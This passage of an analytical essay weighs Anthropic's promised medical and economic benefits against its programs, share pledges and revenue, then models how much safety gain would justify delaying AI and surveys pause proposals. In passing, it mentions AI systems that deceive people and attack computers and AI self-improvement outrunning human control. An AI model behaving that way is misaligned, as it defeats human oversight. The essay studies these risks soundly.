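|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
| Developing ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

Data analysis made up nearly half of the research sessions in Claude Code, while ideas and hypotheses made up only 2.1 percent. Researchers mostly turn to Claude after they have their data.

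Amodei's central forecast is a tenfold speed-up in biology. The average researcher spends 28.6 percent of their time collecting data, so if AI made everything else instant but collecting data took as long as before, research could go at most 1 / 0.286, or about 3.5, times as fast. The limit is probably lower for biologists in wet laboratories, who probably spend more of their time on data. Amodei's virtual biologist is supposed to overcome this limit, but scientists' present use of Claude is a long way from that.

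Scientists seem to think AI is helping with the wrong parts of their work. Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers, all active AI users and most of them in the life and health sciences. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that they rated developing ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than their use of Claude would suggest.

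The study has limits that could favour either side. Counting sessions is a poor way to measure scientific value, since one good hypothesis may be worth more than 1,000 charts. EconoTimes also links the sessions to Anthropic's consumer products, so the study may miss work that drug companies do under business contracts. Progress towards new treatments is most likely to be found at those companies.

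### Programs with a stated public purpose

Outside its ordinary business, Anthropic has announced three large commitments. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, gives their sizes:

| Program | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI and the labour market (before mid-October 2026) | $200 million | To study AI's effects on jobs and respond to them |
| Claude Corps (June 2026) | $150 million | To place early-career workers at nonprofits and help the nonprofits use AI |
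| San Francisco Foundation (November 2026) | $50 million | To support Bay Area nonprofits through 2027 |

Together they come to $400 million. Canelakes also counts $40 million that Anthropic gave this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but classifies it as policy spending rather than charity.

None of the three programs has curing disease or reducing poverty abroad as its stated purpose. The largest responds to job disruption that Anthropic expects its own technology to help cause. Spending money on this is responsible, but it addresses a harm Amodei warns about in his essays rather than advancing the promised cures. The San Francisco grant helps people near the company's headquarters. Its first $500,000, or 1 percent of the total, went to a food bank, a homeless shelter, a social-services charity and a firefighters' toy program.

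Claude Corps could do more for health or poverty, depending on which nonprofits take part. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the fellows and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each plus free Claude credits. At 400 hosts, the cash grants would total only $4 million. The credits are useful to a charity and cost Anthropic less than their list price. They also get several hundred organisations used to relying on its product.

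Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it does most of its mission work inside the company because that work has for-profit value as well as public benefits. The work consists of safety and interpretability research, applied biomedical research, and discounts on Claude for nonprofits and scientific institutions. Anthropic has also opened a biology laboratory, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

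The explanation makes sense, since drug companies might buy a model that is good at biology, and the same model might help cure a disease. But this overlap makes the spending harder to count. A university discount costs Anthropic the difference in price if the university would have bought Claude anyway, and only the cost of computing if it wouldn't have. Money spent on biomedical research may also improve a product that Anthropic sells to everyone. Alphabet has made its effort easier to follow by putting drug design in a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, so outsiders can at least compare the $7.7 billion it has raised with the trials it has announced.

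### The shares set aside for giving

Anthropic's share contributions and pledges are hundreds of times larger than its programs. In October 2026 it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and it has since contributed 846.8 million shares to it, just under 5 percent of the company after the IPO. About half of the staff have pledged some of their shares to charity. Anthropic matches these pledges three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares.

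Canelakes reports TechCrunch's estimate that the first two plans, including the company's match, could be worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. The table shows the parts of that estimate adjusted to the IPO price of $83, along with the Associated Press's figure for the founders.

| Source of shares | Value at $83 a share | What could delay or stop the giving |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic controls the fund and has announced no timetable |
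| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Many employees cannot give most of their shares before spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | It depends on the employees' pledges |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | The pledges are revocable, and the founders may have to wait up to a year |

The total is about $248 billion, of which 45 percent comes from the founders. This total is around 17 percent of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value at the IPO price. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that Anthropic put the share at roughly 20 percent in October. New shares sold since then explain part of the gap, and TechCrunch's figure for the employees is an estimate.

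These values can change quickly. Between Thursday 19 November and the following Monday, the share price fell from about $95 to $87.64, which cut the $156 billion estimate by $12 billion. That reduction is 30 times the combined size of the three programs.

#### The fund

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a traditional charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

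Until the fund gives something away, Anthropic has only moved shares from one part of itself to another. US law requires most private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their assets each year, but a company-owned fund like this one has no such minimum. Business Today pointed out in October that Anthropic had not explained how it would govern the fund, who could receive money or when. The company has promised more detail in the coming months.

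The fund can also grow. Whenever Anthropic's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline, its board may add up to another 2 percent of the company. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the IPO price, so the first increase would become possible at about $124.50 a share. The fund's stake could then be worth more than twice as much as before:

growth of the fund = 1.5 (higher share price) × 7/5 (larger stake) = 2.1

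Anthropic presents the fund as a way to give the public a larger share of its success. The fund also makes public benefit a reason for Anthropic to become as valuable as possible. People who want the fund to help workers who lose their jobs, or to fight disease, have a reason to hope that Anthropic outsells its rivals. If Anthropic slowed down for safety and lost value, the fund would have less money.

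Ordinary shareholders would struggle to block these additions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic created, elects four of the seven directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. This arrangement protects the plan from investors who would rather keep the money, but it also leaves outsiders with little power to make the board use its discretion.

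#### The founders and employees

The founders' pledges are the least certain part. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided on the timing, amounts or recipients. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder as holding 241 million to 245 million shares. If they keep their pledges, each will still have about $4 billion in shares at the IPO price.

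Keeping the pledges would reduce the founders' wealth but not their control. They vote together through a single special share, and Mint reports that each can sell or give away 98 percent of the stock he or she held at the IPO before losing a say in how that share is voted. Each founder also planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering, for a total of $1.75 billion. That is more than four times the size of the three programs, though the founders could give that money away too.

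There is some reason to expect them to follow through on their pledge. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) recounts that Jared Kaplan and Amodei first bonded as doctoral students on a car journey, discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. They had hardly any money then, so their interest cannot have started as publicity for a stock offering. But people's plans can change once they have billions of dollars, and a pledge they can withdraw is weak evidence of what they will do in ten years.

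Anthropic's employees may be the most likely to fund the benefits that Amodei described for poor countries. Pollard reports that nonprofits hope for gifts to causes from global health to animal welfare. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing has influenced many donors in the technology industry, sees a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. Employees also have an incentive to pledge because, according to thezvi, Anthropic will give them special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged. However, many are likely to use donor-advised funds, which let donors claim a tax deduction now and choose charities later, and these have no annual payout requirement either.

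If all this money reaches good charities, it could be an enormous benefit. Valued at the IPO price, the $136 billion from the company and its staff is more than a fifth of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. But this is different from the benefit Amodei described in his essay, where he argued that AI itself would speed up medicine and growth. A donation of Anthropic shares would do just as much good if the company had made its money outside AI.

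### Program spending as a share of revenue

One way to compare promise and practice is to divide what Anthropic has committed to programs with a stated public purpose by its revenue:

program share = program commitments / revenue = $0.4 billion / $33.24 billion = 1.2 percent

The result uses the three commitments and revenue from the first nine months of 2026. It favors Anthropic in one way, because the company will pay the money over several years. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $400 million in just over two days. By its own estimate, it also earned four to six times as much from customers who were breaking its rules.

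The measure is also unfair to Anthropic because it leaves out the company's own biomedical research and discounts. These would have to cost about $1.3 billion over the same nine months to raise the share to 5 percent. Anthropic describes them by type rather than by cost, and publishing a separate cost figure for each would improve the comparison more than anything else.

With the shares counted, the fund's $70 billion is more than twice the nine months' revenue, but the ratio isn't very informative because the fund is accumulated wealth, while revenue is earned over time. A fairer comparison would use what the fund pays out. If it gave away 5 percent a year, as a private foundation would have to, it would distribute about $3.7 billion at the price of 23 November. That would be about 5.5 percent of revenue at the third-quarter rate and far more than the existing programs provide. So far, Anthropic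 has announced no payments from the fund.

| What is included | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Three programs | $0.4 billion, over several years | 1.2% of the first nine months of 2026 |
| A hypothetical 5 percent annual payout from the fund | $3.7 billion a year | 5.5% of revenue at the third-quarter rate |

A low share doesn't prove that the promises are insincere. Amodei wrote in 2024 that market forces would produce many of AI's benefits without special effort. If he is right, a company could deliver cures by selling a good product to drug developers, without a charitable program. A young company may also do more good by investing now and giving later, if its investments keep growing.

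But Amodei also wrote that his dream scenario for poor countries would not happen by default. Market forces do little for people who cannot pay, so separate programs matter most in these countries, yet the three largest commitments are not directed at them. The fund and the employees' gifts could support such programs, but nobody is required to use them that way.

### Whether coding pays for cures

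Anthropic's defenders can reply that coding revenue pays for the models that will later help science. This follows from the company's own reasoning that commercial success pays for frontier research. It is also consistent with the company's finances, since in the first half of 2026 its customers covered computing costs that most public research budgets could not have covered. The model that programmers pay for is general-purpose, so biologists can use it too.

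Coding may do more than bring in money. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is AI that improves AI. Under that plan, models that are better at coding help to build better models of every kind, including ones that are better at biology. This is the most direct route from today's revenue to Amodei's forecasts, but it depends on AI improving AI, which he now says could outrun people's control.

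The reply is plausible, but three kinds of evidence would make it much stronger. Anthropic could show that models trained mainly to satisfy paying programmers also improve steadily at biology, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments. It could report how much of its computing power goes to biomedical work and whether that share is rising. Drug developers could also compare a general model with specialised software on the same problems, since AlphaFold achieved its results without the support of a coding business.

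The argument that today's revenue supports later benefits also needs a deadline. Without one, no absence of cures could ever count against it. Amodei's schedule puts most of them between about 2032 and 2038. A test could start sooner by counting the drug candidates that Claude has helped to design and how many of them enter trials. These early milestones are a fairer test than cures, because slow trials would delay cures even if the argument is correct.

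### Benefits without a program

A general tool may also do a great deal of good that isn't recorded under any program. If it helps a nurse finish her paperwork an hour earlier, she has more time for patients, and a farmer may get useful advice from it about a crop disease. Anthropic would count both as ordinary use. Customers tend to buy a product only when they value it at more than they pay, so revenue can understate the benefit.

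Revenue and programs almost certainly match the promised benefits to some extent. The interviews with 58 customers suggest that businesses are getting more done, and medicine accounted for 7.7 percent of research sessions, or about 10,000 sessions in two months. The total benefit is hard to estimate. A hedge fund's gain may be another trader's loss, and a company that produces more advertisements hasn't clearly made anyone healthier or freer. Many customers would also have bought a rival's model if Claude didn't exist.

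Anthropic's Economic Index, last updated in June 2026, gives the broadest view of everyday use. It covers every US state and hundreds of occupations, and distinguishes people who collaborate with Claude from people who delegate to it. The index can show that nurses use Claude, which is a necessary first step, but showing that their patients do better requires information from outside the software.

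The evidence would have to come from comparisons, like the studies of AlphaFold's users. Researchers could compare waiting times, errors or recoveries at clinics that adopted Claude and similar clinics that didn't.

Claude Corps offers an even better opportunity to measure benefits. If more than 400 suitable nonprofits apply, Anthropic could choose the first hosts by lottery and compare them a year later with those still waiting. Differences in meals served or patients treated, rather than sessions, would show the combined effect of the fellows, grants and credits.

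## What delaying AI would cost and save

If Anthropic alone stopped building frontier AI, its rivals would probably deliver the benefits a few months later. An industry-wide slowdown, which Amodei now wants, could postpone them by years. A delay that long makes the argument from AI's benefits much stronger, because people whom AI could have helped cure would die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year.

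About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. If AI prevented all of these deaths from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance only if the delay cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points (62 million divided by 8.2 billion).

Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have published more careful analyses than this simple count of deaths. The cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay ranges from a ten-millionth of a percentage point to about two percentage points, depending on the analysis.

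### If future generations count

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) first makes delay look far worse than 62 million deaths. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and that about 10¹⁰ people could live around each. On these assumptions, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible would seem to need technology to progress as fast as possible.

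Bostrom nevertheless concludes that lowering existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can change the date of space settlement by years or decades at most, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The figure follows if the future lasts about a billion years, since 1 percent of a billion is 10 million. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

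On this view, almost any delay that makes AI safer is worth the lives lost, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation during the delay. Bostrom's 2026 paper cites a model by Binder in which people should wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch is larger than the yearly chance of such a disaster. If the yearly chance of disaster were 0.1 percent, the delay would have to increase the chance of a safe launch by more than 0.1 percent a year.

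The 2003 result depends on treating it as a loss when possible people never exist. In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that someone who cares mainly about existing people should put more weight on speed, because people alive today may die of old age before the benefits arrive. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the same point, according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*. The 2026 paper develops this second view and does not retract the first.

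### Economic growth and longer lives

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In his simplest version, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* for every year of use, and each year carries a chance *δ* of extinction. After *T* years, people consume *c*₀e^(*gT*) each, and humanity has survived with probability e^(−*δT*). The best time to stop is when

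v(c*) = g / δ

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Americans consume about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000, so *v* is now about 6. With 10 percent growth (*g*) and a 1 percent yearly risk (*δ*), which Jones chose for illustration, *g*/*δ* is 10. Society should therefore keep using AI until people are rich enough that *v* reaches 10, after which the risk to their lives outweighs the gain from further growth.

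How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which Jones measures with *γ*. The higher *γ* is, the faster extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When *γ* is 2, for example, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so *v* reaches 10 when *c* is about 1.57.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total extinction risk accepted |
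|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2 percent, *g*/*δ* would be 5. That is below 6, so society should not use AI at all under any of the three values of *γ*. With a *γ* of 1, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent therefore reduces the time society should use AI from 40 years to zero.

In a second version, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and carries a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts it. With a *γ* of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite wealth would raise this limit only to 7.1 percent, because money can only improve people's lives so much. But if AI also halved the yearly death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the limit would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. With a *γ* of 3, it would rise from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Halving the death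 rate raises the limit this much because it gives people more years of life, which is also what extinction would take away.

The case for accepting AI's risks therefore rests mostly on the health forecasts in a benefit vision. Faster growth justifies very little risk, at least for people as rich as today's Americans and moderately averse to risk. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to take the risk, since extra consumption is worth more to them.

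He also finds that caring more about the future can make society accept more risk, which seems to contradict "Astronomical Waste". In one calculation with infinite wealth, halved death rates and a *γ* of 2, giving more weight to the future raises the limit from 30 to 91 percent. The birth rate stays the same, so longer lives mean a permanently larger population.

The contradiction mostly disappears if society can wait. Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so rejecting AI means giving up longer lives for good. If society could adopt the same AI a year later, cutting a 20 percent risk by about 0.4 percentage points would justify the wait, even in the calculation where a 91 percent risk is acceptable. Jones writes that it may be best to delay AI until safety work has lowered the risk.

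Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of pausing. Houlden later found that, because of an error, his code had selected pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. The corrected results show that pausing is worthwhile in some cases that the original results had missed.

### If only people alive today count

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom compares humanity's choice about developing superintelligence with that of a heart patient who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because a healthy person has no reason to play it, whereas everyone alive today will die without some new treatment.

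In his simplest case, people can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it works, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately with a risk *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

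Like Jones's limits, these compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait for *t* years while safety research lowers the risk, *p*(*t*). Expected remaining life is

E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t))

The first term is the number of years people can expect to live during the wait. The second is the many years of life that follow a successful launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. The table shows the delay that gives the longest expected life, with figures from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

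| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The longest delays in the table occur when the risk is high and safety research makes slow progress. Waiting achieves nothing if research makes no progress, and a short delay is enough if progress is very fast.

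Bostrom's answer can change just as much with assumptions that aren't about the technology. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. If people value each year of the future 3 percent less than the one before, the best delay rises to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it drops to zero. If people also care less about extra years when they already have many, it rises again to 1.1 years.

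The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year of a delay, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own figure for daily deaths. People are much less likely to die when they are young, so most of those alive today would survive a short delay.

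### Objections to adding up individual deaths

Jones's model and Bostrom's 2026 models both treat extinction as many individual deaths at once. Jones points out that in his model, an event certain to kill 10 percent of people is as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He adds that many people instinctively disagree, and that taking their view into account could mean accepting less risk. They have a good reason to disagree, because if 10 percent of people died, the other 7.4 billion could have children and rebuild.

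In a footnote, Bostrom writes that his risk figure can also mean the expected share of people killed. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of humanity would be worthwhile in his simplest case, because the other 3 percent would live so long that the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom does not recommend this, and he uses more complicated models partly because people may not value a 1,400-year life 35 times as much as a 40-year one. But a patient deciding whether to have surgery is not choosing whether to kill most people for the benefit of a few.

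People also have different interests in when AI arrives. In Bostrom's basic model with a 20 percent risk, someone with ten years left to live would accept a one-year delay only if it lowered the risk by at least 8 percentage points, while someone with 60 years left would need a reduction of only 1.3 points. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch. He rejects one argument for a later launch, that people have had a full life by about 70, because AI might restore old people's health.

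Readers of the forum version challenged the whole approach. One objected that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that he does not fully endorse the approach either, but thinks it worth studying as one part of a more complex moral view. He added that people care about their parents too, which favours developing AI sooner. He left the question of how to minimise extinction risk to future work.

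Another reader argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. The arithmetic supports this objection. If an invention had a 1 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, their life expectancy would rise to 53.6 years. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, they should accept up to a 25 percent risk of extinction to try it. If each generation had taken such a gamble, humanity would probably not have lasted long.

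A third reader defended the focus on living people, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues. When the researchers asked in the most straightforward way, participants did not consider extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that many people's views are closer to Bostrom's 2026 model than to "Astronomical Waste", though it does not show that those views are right.

The strongest reaction came from Olle Häggström, who in *full speed ahead* accuses Bostrom and Amodei of arguing for accelerationism, the view that developers should build AI faster, and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his analysis supports any particular policy. But he also suggests moving quickly towards AGI, then possibly slowing down near the end, so Häggström's description fits that part of his advice. It no longer fits Amodei, who has since called for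 slower progress.

### Amodei's "extra year or two"

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time to improve safety. He did not say by how much. The table shows how large the reduction would have to be for a delay to be worthwhile if the risk of extinction started at 20 percent. Each figure applies one author's assumptions to a delay. For Jones, this means adding a year or two without AI to his second version.

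| Assumptions | Cut needed for one year's delay | Cut needed for two years' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2003 paper: all future lives count | 0.0000001 points | 0.0000002 points |
| Jones: *γ* of 2, and AI halves the death rate | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Bostrom's 2026 paper: life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |
| The same paper: life expectancy rises to 1,400 years | 2 points | 4 points |
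| The same, but with the actual number of deaths today | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |

If AI raised growth but did not lengthen lives, Jones's limit would be 4.9 percent. Society should then reject AI that carried a 20 percent risk, and delaying it would be worthwhile even if the delay made it no safer.

If "greatly reduce" means at least halving a 20 percent risk, a two-year delay easily passes every test in the table, but a smaller reduction might not be enough. If safety research lowered the risk by a tenth each year, the risk would fall to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. On the test that assumes 1,400-year lives, a one-year delay would then barely pass, while a two-year delay would narrowly fail but still pass all the other tests.

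Delay is also harder to justify when the starting risk is lower. With 1,400-year lives and a starting risk of 5 percent, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk by 4.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. At 1 percent, no reduction could justify even a one-year delay. Amodei believes that careful development can make the risk very small. The closer developers already are to that goal, the weaker the case for delay if only living people count, but the case stays strong if future generations count too.

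The promised cures affect the result mainly through how much life they would add. Suppose superintelligence had only a 10 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years of life and otherwise left their lifespans unchanged. To be worthwhile, a one-year delay would still have to cut a 20 percent risk by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2 points if those lifespans were certain. The difference is small because even a small chance of so many extra years dominates the calculation. Slow clinical trials would not change the result much either, because delaying AI by a year would still delay the cures by about a year.

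The hardest part to establish is whether the risk would fall fast enough. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to make later ones safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. Researchers plausibly learn more from systems that can deceive people and attack computers than from systems that can't. But having more to study doesn't guarantee that later models will be safer, and nobody has measured how much a year of research lowers the chance of extinction.

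Bostrom makes a similar argument about useful research time, but he would put the slowdown later. He expects safety research to progress fastest once AGI exists and researchers can test the actual system before releasing it widely. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent for the following five years. A 20 percent risk would fall to about 10.5 percent in the first 1.3 years, but another year would remove only half a percentage point, so the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years.

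If AGI were five years away and developers could choose their speed, the best course under this kind of model would be to build it as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Amodei proposes nearly the reverse for the years before critical capability. The disagreement depends on how much researchers can learn from today's models about more dangerous ones. Bostrom's rates are assumptions, and if researchers can learn as much from current models as Amodei thinks, slowing down now would be more useful than in Bostrom's scenarios. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or last too long.

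Amodei's slowdown would delay AI's benefits less than a complete halt, because he wants progress to continue at a pace that "will still seem fast". Researchers could keep using existing models and specialised systems to look for treatments. If they succeeded, fewer people would die during any further delay. Bostrom imagines a medical breakthrough that, within five years, slows age-related decline by 90 percent without AGI. People could then wait 50 years for safer superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years.

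## How pause advocates answer the benefit argument

Groups that campaign for a pause want to delay powerful AI for much longer than Amodei's extra year or two. They generally accept that AI could do a great deal of good, but they deny that the benefits justify building more powerful general systems now. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, most people in that movement consider themselves techno-optimists, and many were excited about AI before they began to fear it.

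### What the groups want to stop

PauseAI is a network of volunteers that organises protests and lobbies politicians. PauseAI (2024) proposes to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, until developers can guarantee that the systems are safe. The limit would apply to any general model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or is likely to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI wants individual countries to act now, but it also wants a treaty because, as it concedes in *Mitigating pause failures*, a pause in one country could let a less cooperative country build AGI first.

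ControlAI focuses on superintelligence and lobbies lawmakers directly. ControlAI (2026) reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reprints the statement that ControlAI asks British parliamentarians to sign. Signatories agree that specialised AI in fields such as science and medicine boosts growth and public services, while superintelligence would compromise national and global security.

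The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is the most pessimistic. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their colleagues (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research but would let people keep using current, safe AI applications.

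In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4 (*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, 2023). In October 2025, the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to pause research first and negotiate afterwards.

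| Group | What would stop | Until when | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of general models beyond GPT-4 | Developers can guarantee safety and there is democratic control | A treaty among all UN members, an international agency, chip tracking and inspections |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence | No end date | National laws and an international "trust but verify" regime |
| MIRI | Large training runs and dangerous research | Development can proceed without catastrophic risks | A US-Chinese coalition with extensive verification |
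| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and public support | Left open in the 2025 statement |
| AI Futures Project | AI research and development | Researchers know with high confidence how to build dangerous systems safely | A US pause, followed by a deal with China |

The groups differ most on the next generation of models. PauseAI's limit would stop Anthropic from training another frontier Claude unless it could guarantee the model was safe. A ban on superintelligence alone might not affect that model, so someone could support ControlAI's campaign and still accept much of what the labs do.

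### Benefits postponed

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that waiting is far less dangerous than rushing. If people wait until they can build AGI safely, he writes, almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards, whereas a rushed attempt could kill everyone. The preamble to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, similarly acknowledges the benefits advanced AI could bring once people are more certain they can develop and govern it safely.

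"Almost everyone" is fair for a short pause. At 62 million deaths a year, deaths during a ten-year pause would equal about 8 percent of the world's population, and during a 30-year pause about 23 percent. AI could not have saved all of these people, but those it could have saved would lose the benefit completely. Aguirre accepts that cures will take longer and calls this "a real cost". Whether the delay is justified depends on how much a pause lowers the risk, as the calculations of delay showed.

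Some proposals could also permanently rule out the benefits of superintelligence. PauseAI thinks that controlling such systems may be impossible and that, if so, nobody should ever train them. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal department sets safety rules, but ban superintelligence permanently.

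Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains". Amodei's "powerful AI", as he defines it, would probably qualify, so the bill would ban the technology behind his forecasts unless a later Congress changed the law. The bill's supporters therefore cannot reply that it only postpones the benefits, and they need other kinds of AI to deliver them.

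### A proposal for specialised AI

Many pause advocates say that other kinds of AI could deliver these benefits. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute's announcement of its 2025 statement, recommends controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. Aguirre's essay gives a detailed plan for such tools, which he calls Tool AI.

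He judges a system by its autonomy (how independently it acts), its generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and its intelligence (how well it does them). He thinks the most acute danger comes from systems that are very high in all three.

| Kind of system | Example | How Aguirre would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, but narrow and weak | A bot that bids in auctions | Few restrictions |
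| Highly capable, but narrow and easy to control | AlphaGo | Few restrictions |
| Autonomous and narrow | A self-driving car | Existing regulation, with no extra liability |
| Capable and general, but passive | A system that answers questions but can hardly act | Ordinary liability, with more care as its abilities grow |
| Highly autonomous, general and capable | Full AGI | Strict liability, and no licence without strong guarantees of safety and control |
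| Far beyond human ability | Superintelligence | Prohibition, backed by caps on computation |

Under strict liability, developers must pay for the harm a system causes even if nobody can prove they were careless. Aguirre would also make some executives personally and even criminally liable. He hopes companies would then choose not to build AGI until they could make it controllable.

Aguirre would bar any model from using more than 10²⁷ operations in total to produce its output, including its training, or running faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. Governments could enforce these caps through the few companies that make advanced chips, and the chips could be designed not to join large unapproved clusters. The cap on total computation is 100 times higher than PauseAI's limit on training, and as of March 2025 no existing system had used that much.

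AlphaFold would be well within either limit. Aguirre says it needed only a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. If GPT-4 used about 10²⁵ operations, AlphaFold used about 10²⁰, or a ten-millionth of what he would allow.

#### What people would give up

Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" if they build only tools. He argues that medicine doesn't need a server farm with a million digital geniuses, because it has millions of human researchers who could use better tools. He also cites Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation were enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth.

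Webb's figure is an opinion rather than a measurement, and AlphaFold is an unusually favourable example because it could learn from decades of public data. Amodei's virtual biologist would probably combine all the properties Aguirre wants to keep apart. Aguirre's plan would keep the tools such a biologist might use but leave its work to people.

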